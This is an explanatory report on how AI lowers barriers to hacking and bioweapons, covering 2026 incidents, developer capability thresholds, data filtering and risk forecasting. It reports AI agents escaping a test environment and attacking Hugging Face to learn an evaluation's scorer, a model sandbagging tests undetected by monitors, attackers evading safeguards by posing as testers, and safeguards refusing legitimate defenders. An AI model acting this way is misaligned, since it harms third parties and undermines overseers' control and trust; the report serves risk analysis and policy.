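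Differences in detection rates could easily distort the mix of skilled and unskilled attackers in these cases. Suppose that 80 skilled and 20 unskilled people use AI in attacks, and that investigators catch 10% of the skilled and half of the unskilled. They would record eight skilled attackers and ten unskilled ones, and might conclude that most were novices. Most of the known attackers in 2026 had prior skill, so correcting for this bias would make the skilled share even larger. But security companies may also pay more attention to spies and large gangs than to petty criminals, which would hide novices. The published cases therefore show that many people who could already hack are using AI to do more, but they can't establish how many novices use it for hacking.

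### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents when they left the test environment and broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human attacker directed them. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they did so mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

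This intrusion shows that an attack on a real organisation doesn't always need a skilled person in charge. It is stronger evidence than a success on AISI's practice networks, because the target was a working company and nobody had built in a path for the agents to follow. Google's researcher told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking, but that description fits the attackers' campaigns better than this accident. The intrusion is weak evidence about cost, however, because one of the world's best-funded developers supplied the models and the computing, and a criminal couldn't simply buy the same combination.

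The incident also complicates the case for strict safeguards. Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, points out that safeguards stopped closed models from helping to defend against the attack, while an open-weight model did help. Ng campaigns for open models, so he has reason to stress this. But GTG-1002 and CyberCartel got past safeguards by pretending to be security testers, which suggests that safeguards can block real defenders while letting through attackers who pose as them.

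A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* says that Anthropic, Meta and others had similar incidents over the previous year or so, and that developers hadn't taken basic precautions. Developers therefore need to contain their own agents as well as control who can use them.

### The vulnerabilities of October 2026

In October 2026, several software projects announced critical flaws within about a week, and some commentators called it "Black October". The most serious were in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. They could let an attacker take over a server without a password.

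Researchers at the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find an exploitable flaw in PHP within two weeks. The PHP Foundation had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but hadn't found a way to exploit or fix it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in publicising Calif's finding, but Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found the flaws independently. According to UA.News' *AI finds longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, which relays a report by TIME, a Wiz researcher had given an AI agent a different problem. Eight hours later, the agent reported that it had failed but had noticed something wrong in PHP.

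AI therefore did something that skilled people had been unable to do, but it didn't replace them. The Wiz researcher first assumed that the agent had made a mistake, and the company's specialists spent several days working out the flaw and reproducing it. Ryan Austin of Calif says that he used no models or tools that others couldn't get, according to OKDiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026). But he warned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts", as The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports. The barrier was now low for an expert, but nothing in the discovery shows that a novice could have done the same.

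Attackers reacted quickly once the flaws were public. Cloudflare, which protects websites, saw thousands of exploit attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by late that day, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure*. Governments in Europe and Japan took some of their websites or services offline.

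Far fewer attacks are known to have succeeded. *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026), by the security company Hacktron, reports that one group took over 24 firewalls, which Palo Alto Networks verified, while Wiz had seen no complete success in its own data. An attack that works on one server rarely works on the next without changes. Hacktron found that frontier models made these changes in hours, but the open-weight models it tested couldn't. GLM-5.3's success against Firefox therefore doesn't mean that open-weight models can exploit any published flaw.

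The number of disclosures is a poor measure of harm. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) cites an Epoch AI graph showing that critical flaws disclosed by some of the biggest technology providers and open-source projects rose from a couple of dozen a month a few years ago to about 600. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) points out that this doesn't mean successful attacks have risen at the same rate. Defenders found many of these flaws first, although each disclosure also opens a patch gap.

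The October events led Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, to reconsider his position. In his April Interconnects article, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he had opposed alarm about open-weight models but accepted that one as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview would be more worrying than earlier ones. By early autumn he thought that GLM-5.3 had reached that level, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open from the start. Uren (2026) had drawn the opposite lesson from the same progress, writing for Lawfare in June that open-weight models had made it impossible to keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users.

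On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" may have been the wrong word. He now expects an expensive period in which the software industry has to change how it works. He still doubts that open-weight models will cripple public infrastructure, partly because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, for example, a real attacker would still have had to get people to visit a malicious website.

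Lambert's original evidence was weaker than it seemed, because little more than a month had passed since GLM-5.3's release. Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of a security company, said in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that confirmed breaches usually come to light weeks or months later. The Cairn attacks, for example, breached ten organisations in August and September, but Help Net Security reported them only on 12 November, after Lambert had published both his original judgement and his reassessment. The attackers used GLM-5.2 and exploited mostly familiar kinds of flaw, which fits his prediction that open-weight models would accelerate existing kinds of attack more than they would create new ones.

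## How developers and forecasters judge whether a barrier will hold

A developer has to judge what its model could do before anyone has misused it, whereas Lambert could publish a prediction about open-weight models, wait for evidence and revise it. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't take them back. Governments have to look further ahead, to models that don't exist yet. Developers mostly rely on tests, and some also control what a model learns. Forecasters ask experts or build numerical models of the risk.

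### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Several developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. Testers have difficulty proving that a model lacks a capability, so developers often add the safeguards if they can't rule out that the model has reached a threshold, without waiting for proof that it has.

OpenAI has two such thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in cyber if it removes the bottlenecks to large-scale hacking by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. In November 2025, OpenAI expected its models to cross this threshold "in the near future". It began treating a model as High in cyber about three months later, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

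OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose a test for each of these three skills and set a minimum score, which it calls a canary threshold. OpenAI describes reaching all three thresholds as "necessary but not sufficient" for a model to be rated High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three.

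| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking challenges | Same as GPT-5.3-Codex | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| Exploiting known types of flaw in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Simulated networks completed | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which the web-application test is meant to measure. That test had 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so a gain of three points is about three more successes and could easily be luck. The gain on simulated networks is more convincing, but a model needs only one success in 16 attempts to pass a network. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would pass 81% of the time. This leniency makes sense in a test meant to rule out danger, but it makes a pass weak evidence of reliability.

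Outside testing was less alarming. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios run by the security company Irregular, and Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High label as conservative. OpenAI may therefore have applied the label early, but this probably did OpenAI little harm, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made their large jump in hacking ability only two months later.

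A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal alone. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule this out for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) connects the possible Critical rating with the need for stronger safeguards during training, well before release.

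On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. Working with experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. These results are strong evidence of skill, but the definition requires success against "many" systems and the published cases cover only a few, so OpenAI still had to use judgement to decide that Astra met it.

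OpenAI went from treating a model as High to calling one Critical in just under seven months, and from suspicion to confirmation in 25 days. A developer that waited for confirmation would have had very little time to build safeguards.

OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming the rating. Its policy allows the release of a model that reaches a threshold, but changes which safeguards apply and who can use the capability. At first, only a small group of testers got the advanced hacking features. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on other filters and account monitoring to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

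All of these tests assume that a model that fails was trying to pass. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has reached a threshold, so a refusal can't make the model look safer. Deliberately wrong answers are harder to deal with. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when OpenAI set it up to evade monitoring, could underperform on tests without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI's other tests found Astra more obedient than its predecessor. Still, a low score from such a model is weaker evidence of inability than the same score was a few years ago.

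### Anthropic's two thresholds in biology

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons closely match two kinds of expertise barrier. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons.

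Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, although the company finds it hard to be fully confident of this (*System Card*, 2026). The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. It also scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average 0.22. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial gives reason to doubt that such scores mean a model would significantly help novices. But the trial tested models from 2025, so it can't rule out CB-1 capabilities in newer ones.

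Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same way. Sonnet 5.5 belongs to the company's cheaper range, so Anthropic already can't rule out the capability in models beyond its most expensive ones.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the CB-2 threshold. Experts rated how much the model helped them devise catastrophic scenarios from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median was 2, and nobody gave a 4. They found errors of a factor of ten or more, guesses presented as figures, and few original ideas. People who knew enough to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while others carried them forward. Such ratings are noisy, however. Of the three chemistry experts, two considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0.

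In another exercise, five biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the teams had specialists in plant disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialist teams' plans from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this case. Five teams is a very small sample, and designing a defence is different from building a weapon, but the result is directly relevant to whether a model can replace a specialist.

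Anthropic thus applies different standards to its two thresholds. Because it can't rule out that a model has reached CB-1, it assumes the model has, whereas for CB-2 it makes an overall judgement and accepts some doubt. In June 2026, Anthropic called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. The difference in standards matters less in practice because Anthropic restricts access to advanced biology on both Mythos models anyway.

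The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2, the next version, from November 2026, isn't CB-2 either, but asks what result would have changed the company's mind. In a new exercise, graders estimated that reproducing participants' plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Each model does a little better than the last, and Anthropic hasn't said which score would be too high. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* says that the finding depends heavily on exercises with people, which are slow to repeat, and that the newest automated test for CB-2 it knows of dates from May 2026.

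The threshold's wording has changed too. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the current one applies only to models that can replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, though its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as an updated threshold. The new wording is more specific, which helps testers, but sounds harder to meet. Without a score fixed in advance, outsiders can't tell whether a company under commercial pressure is applying the same standard to each new model.

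A careful finding doesn't help if the safeguards it calls for aren't running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biology filters were off for some contractors' work for about 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this itself and downgraded an assessment it had made in February.

### Training a model to be dangerous before releasing it

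Refusals and filters protect a hosted model, but an open-weight developer has to assume that someone will remove them. Testing the model as released therefore reveals little about the risk. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) studied how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI was about to release. The hypothetical attacker had strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, but lacked the means to train such a model from scratch.

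They then trained two copies of the model as an attacker might, making one as good as possible at biology and the other as good as possible at hacking. Neither copy would refuse requests. They compared both with OpenAI's o3, and also compared the biology copy with the best open-weight models then available. They did not release either copy.

On four tests from SecureBio, the biology copy did about as well as o3 overall and scored 3 to 5 points higher than an open-weight DeepSeek model with web access. It scored lower than o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and one point higher on the fourth. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking copy barely improved on the original and, like o3, completed none of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints.

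OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. The margin in biology may have been small, because OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High only weeks earlier.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, because releasing a model adds little danger if attackers can already download an equally good one. They concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability. The true addition was probably smaller than their scores suggest, because they didn't give the other models the same dangerous training.

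This reasoning is sound for any one release but can fail over a series of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that the best open-weight model scores 40 on a test of dangerous knowledge, that developers consider 4 extra points negligible, and that every three months one of them releases a model that scores 4 points above the previous best. The best score is 56 after a year and 72 after two. Every release passes the comparison, but nobody has considered whether a score of 72 is acceptable. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend judging the absolute level of risk as well.

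A fixed limit stops the baseline from rising only if every capable developer respects it. Once one of them publishes a model above the limit, the others prevent very little harm by holding back. The outcome therefore depends on the least cautious developer near the frontier, which may be in a country where the limit isn't binding.

Worst-case tests also go out of date. The hacking copy mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or stopping too soon, and better harnesses can fix some of this without changing the model. Later open-weight models also had fewer of these weaknesses. In July 2026, less than a year after the gpt-oss release, Kimi K3 took over AISI's simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The two organisations' networks aren't comparable, but a finding about one open-weight model in 2025 gave no lasting assurance about open-weight models in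 general.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Leaving dangerous text out of the training data is meant to keep a model from learning what it contains. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, consider careful selection of training data the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model. The best-known evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological threats. The filtering added less than 1% to the cost of training.

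The filtered models did little better than chance on questions about hazardous biology, and no worse than unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over as many as 10,000 steps, but much of the gap with the unfiltered models remained. Safeguards that developers add after a model has learned the material had typically failed within a few dozen steps of training.

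That extra training takes about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, which costs under \$30 at the prices used earlier. The filter therefore adds little to the computing cost of acquiring the missing knowledge. Its main effect is that someone must find a very large amount of suitable text and recognise what is suitable, which is harder for a novice than for an expert.

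Filtering also limits only what a model learns in training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information if someone included it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as their models. A model that large might infer more of the missing information from the ordinary science left in its training data, but nobody seems to have tested this at that scale.

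Reducing the amount of biology in a model's training data, without removing all the hazardous material, appears to do very little to limit its ability in biology. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out the most hazardous documents and roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data hadn't been reduced in this way. After similar further training, the two did about equally well in biology. Reduced data may still contain every important fact at least once, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the hazardous material completely. Complete removal also has a drawback, because people working on vaccines need some of the same knowledge.

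Filtering training data is less suited to hacking than to biology. Much of the hazardous knowledge in biology is in a fairly small and recognisable set of documents, whereas hacking requires an understanding of programming, networks and operating systems that an ordinary coding assistant also needs. The model copy that Wallace and colleagues trained for hacking was held back mainly by poor planning and tool use, and no developer would want to filter those skills out. A model can also learn to hack without reading about hacking, by practising on targets that show whether an attack worked. Bengio and colleagues recommend shared data filters for biology but don't list them among their priorities for cyber, where they want harder tests and faster fixes.

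Even in biology, a filter protects the public only until an equally capable unfiltered model is available to download. A fixed limit on releases has the same weakness.

### Forecasts that were years out

Testing and filtering apply to models that developers have built or are building. For future models, governments depend on forecasts. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) about human-caused epidemics. The experts' median estimate was a 0.3% chance per year of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Assuming AI models matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, their median estimate rose to 1.5%.

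Most experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute didn't expect an AI model to match a top team of virologists on a virology troubleshooting test before 2030. When the institute and SecureBio checked, they found that o3 had already done so in April 2025, within months of the forecast and about five years earlier than predicted. Ajeya Cotra had also underestimated the pace of algorithmic progress.

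In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, far fewer novices succeeded than experts and forecasters had expected. Experts seem to underestimate how soon models will pass a test and overestimate how much a model that passes it will help a beginner. The annual risk is therefore not necessarily 1.5% now. Someone who gave that figure because they expected a model that passed the test to make novices competent might now choose a lower one, at least for models of that generation.

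It is also hard to tell from experience which figure is right. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be 97% if the risk were 0.3% a year and 86% if it were 1.5%, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower figure. Forecasts about test scores and trial results are easier to check, so they are a better guide to whose judgement to trust.

The experts in the study also thought that compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, together with stronger safeguards on AI models, would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. This estimate is just as hard to verify, but it shows that they regarded knowledge as only one of several barriers, and thought governments could strengthen another as AI made knowledge easier to get.

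### Multiplying out the risk

An expert who gives a single figure for the risk may not be able to say where it came from. A risk model breaks it into parts that people can argue about separately. In its simplest form,

$$\text{expected harm per year} = N \times a \times p \times H$$

where $N$ is the number of people or groups who would try, $a$ is how many attempts each makes in a year, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $H$ is the harm from a success. The figures below are invented, for a kind of cybercrime that a new model makes easier.

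| | Before the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 2 | 4 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 2% |
| Harm per success | \$5 million | \$5 million |
| Expected harm per year | \$10 million | \$60 million |

Expected harm can rise sixfold even if none of the factors multiplied to estimate it more than doubles. Cheaper inference mostly increases the number of attempts, while a model that supplies expertise increases both the number of attackers and their chance of success. Defenders can reduce the chance of success by fixing flaws, and can limit the harm from a successful attack by keeping good backups.

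The factors aren't independent, though. Suppose the 50 new attackers are novices who succeed 0.2% of the time, and the original 100 succeed 2% of the time. The expected harm is then \$42 million. Applying the 2% rate to all 150 attackers would overstate it by more than 40%.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has built much more detailed models along these lines. Its *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers nine types of cyberattack. Each risk model divides an attack into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. Experts then estimate how an AI model with a given score on hacking benchmarks would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success at each step and the harm caused. SaferAI also used language models to simulate experts. It draws values at random from each estimate's plausible range thousands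 of times and reports the spread of results, rather than multiplying single figures. It found that AI made attacks more effective in all the risk models, but for different reasons in each.

A model of this kind shows which assumption matters most and where a defence would do the most good, but its total is less reliable. If each of the four factors above could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about nine. Each additional step is another place for error. The link from benchmark scores to attacks is especially weak, because models soon reach the top of a benchmark, as Astra did on ExploitBench, and the score then can't reflect further improvement.

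To check the totals, someone would need a fairly complete record of attacks, including failed ones, that shows whether the attackers used AI. The cases that security companies published in 2026 are far from a complete record.

### Treating the lag as preparation time

None of these methods is meant to keep a capability scarce permanently, so some people argue for preparing for its spread. Helen Toner (2025), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes this case in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. The cost of reproducing a capability keeps falling, so withholding it permanently would require increasingly intrusive control over computing. She wants governments and companies to use the buffer to fix software, screen DNA orders and get better at detecting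 outbreaks.

Developers have partly adopted this view. When OpenAI introduced the High safeguards in February 2026, it expected powerful hacking skills to spread quickly whatever it did, and thought that helping defenders would matter most in the medium term. Anthropic gives vetted organisations fuller access to its models' cyber and biology skills. Bengio and colleagues made resilience to misuse one of the four main areas of their 2026 research agenda, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough.

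Firefox offers an early test of the idea. A Mozilla engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes working with Anthropic all year to harden the browser, with each round leaving "fewer, subtler bugs to find". Yet in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, the open-weight GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on every version tested. Early access helped Mozilla find flaws, but the fixes didn't reach users fast enough. Mythos 5.2 also found roughly twice as many flaws as the previous model on Mozilla's measures, so many had remained.

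The obvious criticism is that the buffer is too short. For hacking skills, it has recently been about four to seven months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the overall gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A browser company can do a lot in that time, but a hospital with equipment that its manufacturer no longer supports can't, nor can a legislature that has yet to write a law on DNA screening.

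Developers can lengthen the buffer by giving defenders a finished model some months before everyone else, provided that its weights stay secret and attackers can't get the same skill elsewhere. Delaying training helps defenders less. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards and protect its weights. That gives defenders more time before the new capability exists but no extra time to use it, and rivals who don't depend on copying Claude will use those weeks to catch up.

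Toner's approach is harder to apply to biology than to software, for the reasons Pilz and colleagues gave. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine must be tested, manufactured and distributed. Preparation can still help if it keeps materials from attackers.

Scher and colleagues disagree with Toner more fundamentally, because their proposed treaty aims to prevent superintelligence altogether rather than prepare for it. Toner is writing about misuse by people, who have limited resources and can fail. Someone could consistently accept her approach for hacking tools and theirs for superintelligence, but it would be hard to decide which of the two a model was before anyone had trained it.
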